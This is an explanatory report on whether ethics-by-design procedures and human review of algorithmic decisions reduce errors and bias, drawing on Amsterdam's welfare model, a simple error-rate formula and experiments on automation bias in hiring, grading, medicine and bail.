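On a favourable reading, ethics by design worked in Amsterdam even though the model failed, because the city defined fairness, measured it, found that the model fell short and ended the project. Other authorities did much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Such systems can remain in use for years without anyone knowing whom they wrongly flag.

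People who take this view also question the decision to stop. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to the caseworkers was also a choice, because the city's own test had found them biased. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. If officials would have accepted the same disparities in a human process, they held the model to a higher standard. This is partly justified, because a model applies the same error to every application, but it doesn't justify leaving the caseworkers' bias unaddressed.

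De Zwart, by contrast, thinks the city used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and still continued with a fundamentally bad idea. The Participation Council had asked it to stop in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. By stopping then, the city could have saved the money and spared the applicants. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all. She and her colleagues learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

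The procedure itself probably did not stop the project either. The project manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have struggled to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. A less cautious politician might have given the team the extra time.

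A rule agreed in advance would have made the outcome depend less on one person. In October 2023, the month before the cancellation, the regional audit office advised Amsterdam's executive to discuss with the city council how certain it should be that an algorithm is free of bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive agreed and promised proposals for the first half of 2024, by which time the pilot was over.

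Both readings are partly right because they concern different parts of the process. Amsterdam's tests were valuable, especially the live pilot, which revealed problems the earlier tests had missed. The assessments and approvals beforehand revealed much less about how the model would behave. The city still states in the national register that Smart Check judged applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally, although the entry was last changed in 2025 and marks the model as out of use. Neither the tests nor the approvals could resolve the objection that the city should not score these people at all.

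One case also can't show whether ethics by design makes systems fairer in general. Nobody built a comparison version of Smart Check without the consultations and bias tests, so we can't tell how much worse it would have been.

### Do codes and checklists change what developers do?

The best-known experiment on this question tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing. The code tells members to avoid harm and respect privacy, among other things. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that called for an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code, but these participants' answers did not differ noticeably from those of the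 control group.

This is evidence against relying on a code alone. It is weaker evidence about ethics by design, which gives engineers concrete tasks. Reading a code before answering a questionnaire is different from having to make a model pass a fairness test before releasing it. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so the participants faced no deadlines or pressure from managers.

More specific tools may work better. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, asked 23 engineers to think aloud while they worked with a deliberately problematic dataset. The eleven who had a datasheet describing it raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. A plausible reason is that a datasheet contains facts about the data an engineer is using, whereas a code of ethics contains principles that most engineers already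 accept. However, the study was small, and an engineer who mentions a problem may still build the model.

Organisations also have to use the tools they adopt. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms for *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) and found that only three met its assessment framework. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reported that the court had found organisations were not checking their algorithms for bias. In Amsterdam, the regional audit office judged that the city's framework for algorithms, which was still under development, adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks. But the office also told the city to improve its handling of bias, the risk that ended Smart Check.

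Recent research has not settled whether ethics by design makes systems fairer. The AIOLIA project collected proposals but did not test them. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, examines a working system over five years of real decisions. It notes that there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use, and limited evidence of how they behave inside the organisations that run them. Such audits can detect unfair results, but to show that an ethics procedure prevented others, researchers would also need comparable systems built without it.

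### The charge of ethics washing

Critics suspect that many organisations adopt ethics procedures to look responsible and avoid binding rules, a practice they call ethics washing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019). He had served on the European Commission's expert group, whose guidelines supplied the values behind Ethics by Design. He complained that the group included very few ethicists and many industry representatives, and that it had dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which were uses of AI that Europe should rule out. On this view, companies like ethics procedures because they cover how to build a system and rarely whether to build it.

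A Dutch case gives the critics some support. The government used a system called SyRI to identify possible welfare fraud until 2020, when a court in The Hague found it unlawful because it violated the right to private life. Unlike most internal ethics procedures, a court can stop a system against the wishes of the organisation that runs it.

Defenders reply that the misuse of ethics is a poor reason to abandon it. Elettra Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), accepts that companies use the language of ethics for their own ends, but argues that critics are wrong to dismiss moral reasoning altogether. They need it themselves to explain what is wrong with a product, or with a law that permits it. Laws also leave many decisions open. A rule against discrimination does not specify which of the four measures in Amsterdam a welfare office should equalise, so someone in the office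 still has to make that judgement. Those who promote ethics by design generally claim only that it makes an ethical result more likely.

The charge is more convincing against a company like Microsoft, which publishes the number of projects submitted for review but not the number refused, than against Amsterdam. The city disclosed its code, let journalists test the model and abandoned it despite the political damage, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had only wanted to look good. But IJmker's worry applies even to sincere officials, who can follow every protocol so conscientiously that they never return to whether the project is justified.

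A controlled trial could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could give several teams the same data and task, such as selecting benefit applications for a check, and randomly assign half the teams to follow an ethics-by-design method. People who did not know which teams had used the method would then compare the models' wrongful flag rates, their accuracy, and how many teams had advised against building a model at all. There appears to be no published trial of this kind that follows the models into real use. Such a trial would be expensive, and volunteers don't face the pressure of a launch date. A government that commissions many similar systems could run a more realistic test by introducing the method in some offices before others and auditing the results in all of them.

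## When does human review reduce errors, and how can that be measured?

A model that passes every test before launch will still be wrong about some people. Reviewers can correct some of these errors, but they can also introduce new ones by overriding correct outputs. Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

### The error rate after review

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *d* the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change into wrong decisions. If a case has only two possible decisions, such as paying or refusing, then

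error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors that reviewers let through and the second is the errors they add. Without review the error rate would be *e*, so review helps only if *ed*, the errors removed, exceeds (1 − *e*)*f*, the errors added. Rearranged, the condition is

*e* > *f*/(*d* + *f*)

Suppose the reviewers in a benefit office catch 40 per cent of wrong outputs and wrongly change 2 per cent of correct ones. The table shows how their review would affect 1,000 cases from a weaker and a stronger model (all figures are invented).

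| | Model wrong in 10% of cases | Model wrong in 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 | 12 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 18 | 19 |
| Errors after review | 78 | 37 |
| Share of cases overridden | 5.8% | 3.1% |

These reviewers reduce errors only if the model's error rate is above 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8 per cent. Below that rate, they add more errors than they remove. An office that buys a better model without changing its review procedure could therefore make a useful safeguard harmful, even if its reviewers work as carefully as before.

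The last row shows why a low override rate alone doesn't prove deference. With the stronger model, perfect reviewers would have overridden only 3.0 per cent of outputs. The actual reviewers overrode 3.1 per cent but still missed 18 of the 30 errors.

Comparing the override rate with the model's error rate is more useful when overrides are much rarer than errors. If a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers override 1 per cent, they can't have caught more than a tenth of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This is sound over thousands of cases but too harsh over 50, since a model that is wrong 3 per cent of the time has about a one in five chance of making no mistakes in 50 cases.

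### Why a higher catch rate can make things worse

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious when their catch rate is low can increase the total number of errors. Suppose they then catch 60 per cent of wrong outputs but wrongly change 6 per cent of correct ones. With the weaker model, they would correct 60 errors and add 54, leaving 94, compared with 78 before.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, explain this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity from their response bias. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell a wrong output from a correct one. Response bias is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. A warning to be suspicious mainly changes response bias, so *d* and *f* rise together. Better evidence, such as a payslip that the model never processed, can improve sensitivity and raise *d*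 without raising *f*.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment with AI models as reviewers. A model that reviewed its own answers detected errors at the highest rate of any arrangement tested, but it did not significantly improve accuracy, partly because it also rejected 35 per cent of the correct answers. A reviewer from a different family of models detected a smaller share of the errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. People may behave differently, but when they reject correct answers, this also offsets the benefit of the errors they catch.

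### When some errors cost more than others

The formula counts every error equally, but a benefit office may want to weight errors by the harm they cause. Let *B* be the harm that a correction prevents and *A* the harm that a false override causes. Review then reduces harm if *edB* exceeds (1 − *e*)*fA*.

With the stronger model, reviewers correct 12 errors and add 19. The review is still worth having if the 12 were wrongful refusals of people who needed the money and the 19 are improper payments that each do a third as much harm. With the weaker model, reviewers correct 40 errors and add 18, but they cause more harm than they prevent if each added error does three times as much harm as each corrected one.

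Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads entries such as amounts from financial documents. If an error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and a reviewed entry has a probability *r* of still being wrong, review saves money only when the probability that the software is right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. For example (the figures are again invented), if an error costs £200, a review costs £10 and a reviewed entry has a 4 per cent chance of still being wrong, an office should review an entry only if the software is less than 91 per cent likely to be right.

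This suggests reviewing only the doubtful cases. Suppose 21 of the stronger model's 30 errors are among the 100 outputs it marks as uncertain, and the other 9 are among the remaining 900. If the reviewers from the table see only the uncertain outputs, they correct about 8 errors and add about 2, so the total falls from 30 to about 23. It rose to 37 when they reviewed all 1,000. The improvement depends on errors being concentrated in the outputs marked as uncertain, which an office has to check first.

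Judging whether review reduces errors also depends on a realistic estimate of the reviewers' accuracy. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which presents a method for deciding which cases to send to people, assumes that those people are always right. It states this simplification and leaves fallible reviewers to future work. An office that planned its review on the same assumption would have a break-even point of zero, so more review would always look better.

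### Reviewers who make the same mistakes as the model

A reviewer's accuracy when working alone is a poor predictor of how many of the model's errors she will catch. Suppose a caseworker and the model would each be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 10 cases. In about 180 others, only one will be wrong, so their decisions will differ, and a closer look at the file could show which is correct.

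Now suppose both rely on the same outdated income records and give the same wrong answer in 70 cases. The caseworker is still 90 per cent accurate, but nothing about those files would prompt a closer look. However well she resolves the disagreements, those 70 errors will remain unless she obtains evidence from another source. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns of this problem in research, where people and machines may draw on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

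### Two standards of success

An office can check whether reviewed decisions are better than the model's alone, or whether they are no worse than a person's alone. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

Suppose that caseworkers without any model would make 60 errors in 1,000 cases. With the weaker model, review cuts the errors from 100 to 78, which meets the first standard, but the office would make fewer errors without the model. With the stronger model, review raises the errors from 30 to 37, which is still fewer than the caseworkers would make on their own.

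The first standard matters most to an organisation that could let the model decide alone and wants to know whether reviewers are worth adding. The second matters to people whose caseworker now uses a model, and it is also the practical standard where the law requires a human decision. Matching the accuracy of a person working alone can be a success if it saves time. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomised study in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for clinical trials as accurately as people reading the charts themselves, and much faster.

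### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of the scores.

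Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The gap with the better of the two was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, which include most decisions about benefits or bail.

The average combines opposite results. The combination did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one of the experiments, which involved detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with AI advice 69 per cent. When the same experiment used pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest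 that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

This supports Bainbridge's objection to asking people to check a machine that decides better than they do, because it suggests that adding a reviewer is most likely to lower accuracy in that situation. However, the experiments varied too much for the average to predict the result in any particular office. Few resembled office work, and many used crowdworkers or students. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect.

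Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in October 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The update also excluded experiments with simple predictive models, so the older analysis is probably the better guide to a system that gives each claimant a risk score.

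In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examine the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and offer a more hopeful reading. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.17), and with it they tended to do better (*g* = 0.12). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the difference could have another cause. If feedback does help, many real reviewers are at a disadvantage, because nobody tells them later which of their decisions were wrong.

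*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested the first standard directly in an experiment. The 292 participants, just over half of them students at the Swiss technical university ETH Zurich, were asked to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw a short profile of each student and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose the recommendations so that both sources were almost equally accurate. For 108 participants, the recommendation became the prediction. The other 184 could adjust it, and did so 63 per cent of the time.

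The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The predictions missed the student's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 when nobody could adjust them. Yet the people who could make adjustments were more confident in the predictions they submitted. They changed 60 per cent of the worst recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64 per cent of the others, and their changes to the worst ones were smaller.

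This may be partly because participants had no evidence beyond the profile. When a recommendation is badly wrong, the student's profile is probably misleading, as when a student looks weak on paper but did very well in the test, and nothing on the screen would reveal this. A caseworker who can telephone the claimant has a better chance of finding such an error. The loss of 0.6 percentiles is also small. But the result is clear evidence against the assumption that a person with the power to correct a model will improve on it, and it shows that people can override a model often and still review it poorly.

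### How to measure the catch rate

The EDPS calls human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Policies often require "meaningful" oversight instead, and Green objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that they give no standard for deciding whether a particular arrangement qualifies. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists with tests of what reviewers do. A checklist might ask whether reviewers have been trained and whether the system has a stop button. Using one takes few resources, but an office could satisfy every item even if its reviewers caught no errors.

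The number of errors an office notices is also a bad measure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that institutions respond to the errors reviewers detect, while undetected errors grow with the volume of work. If the office in the first column of the table gives its reviewers half as much time and the catch rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, managers will see 20 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 40 and could easily conclude that the model has improved.

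A more direct method is to use seeded errors. The office takes files whose correct answer it has already established, attaches a wrong output to some and the correct output to the rest, and mixes them with real cases in the normal queue. Reviewers may know that such tests happen but not which files are tests, and the office must stop any decision on a test file from reaching a claimant. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct is an estimate of *d*. The test files with correct outputs give an estimate of *f*.

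Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 28 to 54 per cent. With a false override rate of 2 per cent, the break-even point could be between just under 4 and just under 7 per cent, so the office couldn't tell whether review reduces errors when the model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. With 200 catches out of 500, the interval narrows to between 36 and 44 per cent. Even these ranges are too narrow if a few reviewers handled most of the test files, since one careless person could account for many of the misses.

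Measuring the false override rate takes an even larger test because the rate is so low. One false override in 50 correct files is consistent with a true rate from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. An office that seeds only wrong outputs, or only a few correct ones, can give high ratings to reviewers who reject everything that looks unusual.

Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. A score of 0.9 for a claimant with a spotless file is easy to notice, whereas real errors often come from records that would also mislead the reviewer. If the seeded errors are too obvious, the office will overestimate the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

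### Checking real cases

A blind second review avoids this problem because it uses the model's own mistakes. The office draws a random sample of finished cases and gives each file to another qualified person, who decides it without seeing the model output or the first decision. Someone senior then resolves the disagreements. The office can estimate *e*, *d* and *f* together by comparing the settled answer with the model output and the first reviewer's decision.

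A blind second review takes a lot of work. If the model is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, the office must re-examine 1,000 files to find about 30 errors, which is fewer than in a small seeded test. The second reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong about 2 per cent of the correct outputs, they will report about 19 errors that don't exist, so the disagreements need a further check. And if they work from the same misleading records as everyone else, they will confirm some wrong decisions. A sensible office would use seeded errors often and a blind second review occasionally, to check whether the seeded errors are realistic.

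An outcome audit instead looks at what happened later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated research work and record whether a person reviewed each item, what defects it had, and whether they were found during review or afterwards. A benefits office could keep a similar log, using appeals and later corrections as evidence.

A log of reviewers' corrections and successful appeals tends to overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch, because it omits errors that nobody appealed. Suppose reviewers correct 12 errors and appeals reveal another 6. The catch rate appears to be 12 out of 18, or 67 per cent. If 12 more claimants were wrongly refused and never appealed, the true rate is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent.

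### The outcomes that nobody sees

For some decisions, even a thorough audit can't identify wrongful refusals, because the refusal removed the chance to see what would have happened. An investigator can still establish whether a claimant's income was below the limit last month, but not whether a rejected borrower would have repaid or a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An office that judges its reviewers only by the people they approved will learn about wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals.

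A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, but a court can't reasonably release dangerous suspects as a test. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) instead randomizes whether the judge sees the model's output in each case.

Suppose 2,000 arrested people are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees a risk score only for the second. Nobody knows how many people in either group would stay out of trouble if released without bail, but the number should be about the same in both. If the judge releases 700 people without bail who then behave well in the first group, and 680 in the second, the second group must contain about 20 more people who had to post bail unnecessarily. Researchers can also count the people in each group who were released and reoffended. They can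 therefore calculate the difference in errors between the two procedures, although they can't calculate the total for either.

They applied this to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a simple formula based on age and criminal history recommended cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 25 per cent when the judge had. Seeing it did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The recommendations alone would have been worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because they imposed bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. On those two outcomes, the judge with the score met the first standard and showed no sign of failing the second. However, these are interim results from one county, and the score was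 less accurate than the judge, a condition under which the pooled experiments also favoured human review.

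## In which experiments do reviewers accept wrong model outputs?

Researchers can plant wrong outputs more freely than a benefit office can, because no claimant loses money when a participant misses one. Experiments have used job applications, school grades, drug treatments and medical scans, and participants usually accepted many of the errors. How far the results apply to real review depends on what the researchers compared and whether participants could have found the errors.

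### Shortlisting job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each scenario showed five CVs. Two belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally good. The fifth applicant lacked the qualifications. Participants had four minutes to choose three people for interview.

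Everyone completed one scenario without recommendations, then three with recommendations from a simulated AI system. One set of recommendations was neutral and included one white and one non-white applicant. Another was severely biased and included both applicants of one race and neither of the other. The third was moderately biased and favoured one race about as often as three real language models had in a separate test.

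Participants who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose three of the other four, so they always chose two applicants of one race and one of the other. Someone choosing at random from those four would choose both of the severely biased system's picks half the time. Participants chose both in an estimated 85 to 91 per cent of scenarios, depending on the type of job and which race the system favoured. Without recommendations, they had favoured white applicants for high-status jobs 49 per cent of the time.

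Participants followed moderate bias even more closely. When the system favoured white applicants for high-status jobs in 74 per cent of cases, participants did so in 75 per cent. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Her results suggest that obvious bias did little to deter them either.

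Participants who rated the recommendations as poor also followed them in some conditions. When the system recommended only non-white applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were much less likely to favour white applicants. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, although few participants seem to have had much.

However, no single recommendation in this experiment was wrong. If four applicants are equally good, a participant loses nothing by letting the system break the tie, and the discrimination appears only when someone adds up the choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reviewer won't filter out a model's bias, but weaker evidence that reviewers accept a bad candidate because a model recommends him, since the system never recommended the unqualified applicant. Participants chose that applicant anyway in 345 of 2,300 scenarios. The researchers excluded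 those 345, so the published results come from the more attentive part of the sample.

The university also reports that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a race with high or low status. In the paper, this drop is only a trend, and none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

### Correcting a grade that is plainly wrong

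Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave reviewers an error they could find by counting. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, beside a list that marked each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four parts marked correct, so the student deserved 8 and the suggested grade was too harsh. Others saw only one part marked correct, so the student deserved 2 and the grade was too lenient.

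The researchers also randomly varied who had supposedly given the grade, a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then entered a grade of their own. The outcome was the distance between that grade and the correct one:

grading gap = |teacher's grade − correct grade|

The gap would be 3 if a teacher left the 5 in place and 0 if the teacher corrected it fully.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Correct grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI system" |
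|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers let more of the harsh error stand when they believed it came from an AI system. The researchers estimated the increase at 22 per cent after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age and subject. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14 per cent. For the lenient error, the difference between the two labels was small enough to be due to chance.

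The table shows that teachers left larger gaps when correcting lenient grades than harsh ones, under both labels. The label made little difference to how well they corrected lenient grades. They corrected harsh grades less well under the AI label, but they also had trouble correcting a colleague's errors. An organisation that blames only automation bias would miss this more general tendency to stay close to a suggested number.

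The averages also don't show how many teachers caught the error. A gap of 1.5 could mean that every teacher moved halfway towards the correct grade, or that half of them corrected the error fully and the other half did nothing. A benefit office would want to know which, because many of its decisions are yes or no.

The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but the result doesn't suggest that choosing reviewers who are comfortable with computers would solve the problem.

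The teachers' scepticism also didn't stop them from accepting the AI's grading mistakes. Their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

Each teacher graded one exercise in a survey, and no real student was affected. In a real classroom, teachers might try harder, but they would also have less time and no list of which parts were correct. The experiment is most useful for measuring the effect of the AI label, because everything else on the screen was the same.

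### Treating patients whom the AI has misclassified

A reviewer who can't see an error in the file might still discover it from the outcome. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. Labels, supposedly from an AI system, described 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

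The labels made no difference to recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug had been for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Drug works equally well for all | Drug works for nobody |
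|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, many patients went without a drug that would have helped them. In the second, physicians treated most of the "highly sensitive" patients with a useless drug and believed it worked.

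The physicians' rating of 51 in the first experiment was close to the 47 they gave a drug that had no effect at all, so it probably isn't a sign that they learned something. They may have chosen the middle of the scale when they were unsure.

Participants had the information they needed on the screen, but using it took some work. At the average treatment rates in the second experiment, a physician would have seen roughly 24 of 35 treated patients and 18 of 25 untreated patients recover. Comparing the two rates shows that the drug is useless. The first experiment was more misleading because following the labels produced results that seemed to confirm them. About 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 14 of the others, but only because more of them received the drug.

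The physicians have a reasonable defence. They knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and had no reason to think the system was experimental. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds not to, and Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible caution. The defence is stronger for the early patients than for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

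The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels from a human source and no group that saw no labels. In an earlier version by the same researchers, with members of the public and no mention of AI, people made the same mistake. So the results show that people can accept a wrong classification despite contrary evidence, but they don't show that people are more likely to do so when the classification comes from a machine.

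### The mammography benchmark

The most quoted figures on automation bias come from medical imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the suggestions as simulated and wrong for 12 of 40 images.

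*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes an experiment in which radiologists chose the right grade about 80 per cent of the time when the model's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers and 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

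These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with no suggestion, so some of the fall may reflect the loss of useful help rather than harm from bad advice. The size of the difference between groups is also uncertain because there were only 27 readers across three groups.

The 30 per cent error rate is a more serious obstacle to applying the result. If the model were wrong in only 3 per cent of cases, and inexperienced readers were as accurate as before both when it was right and when it was wrong, they would choose the right grade about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent in the experiment. But readers might catch a smaller share of the errors if errors were this rare, since frequent mistakes can make people suspicious. We can't predict from this experiment what share of a better model's errors they would catch.

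Results from real screening have been much better. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. The trial measured the total effect of a good system, while the 2023 experiment measured what happens in the cases where a system fails, so the two results are compatible. A hospital needs both because a model can improve the average while leaving some patients worse off.

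### Does experience protect reviewers?

A smaller experiment with brain scans found a sharper difference between novices and experts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 cases, once with AI marks and once without. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless structure as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. With AI, the count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

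Experience appears to help most when it lets the reviewer form an independent opinion about the image. That would also explain why hiring experience made no detectable difference in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where the CVs gave little reason to prefer one applicant to another. But the review that reports the mammography figures also describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

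*From model failure to system harm* cites a larger randomised study, of 457 clinicians, in which a systematically biased model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. That loss is substantial but much smaller than the one in the mammography experiment. The tasks and models differed, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much wrong outputs reduce doctors' accuracy.

### A model that helped more than it harmed

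*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This rule is practical, but a trainee might have made the same mistake alone. To find the errors that the AI introduced, researchers need to know what the same person would have decided without it.

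In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists, two junior and two senior, classify 400 arteries from written MRI reports, first alone and later with help from two language models. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with a classification that experts had agreed on from the same reports. Carotid plaques are deposits in the arteries of the neck, and doctors sort them into types by their contents and surface. Type VI, which involves bleeding or a damaged surface, carries a higher risk of stroke than types IV–V.

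Working alone, the junior radiologists agreed with the experts in 61.75 per cent of their 800 readings. With the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, they agreed in 87.75 per cent. Their most common error, classifying a type VI plaque as type IV–V, fell from 88 cases to 21. This error is more dangerous than the reverse, because a type VI plaque usually leads to closer examination.

However, 33 of the 800 readings, or 4.1 per cent, changed from right to wrong. Assuming these came from the sessions with DeepSeek-R1, about 241 readings must have changed from wrong to right, since the number of correct readings rose by 208. The juniors therefore gained about seven correct readings for each one they lost.

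The losses were mostly in borderline cases, where the report was ambiguous or a plaque had features of two types. In 12 of the 33 losses, a junior radiologist changed a correct type IV–V classification to an incorrect type VI. This error could cause unnecessary follow-up, but it is usually less harmful than missing a real type VI. According to the review for ultrasound specialists, there is a similar pattern in pathology, where an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

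This is good evidence that help from a model can outweigh the errors it introduces, but much weaker evidence that the junior radiologists reviewed the model well. DeepSeek-R1 on its own agreed with the experts on 87.41 per cent of the full set of 866 arteries, almost the same rate as the juniors with its help on the smaller set. The juniors could therefore have reached that level by accepting nearly everything it suggested. The senior radiologists reached 92.25 per cent, which suggests that they corrected some of its errors.

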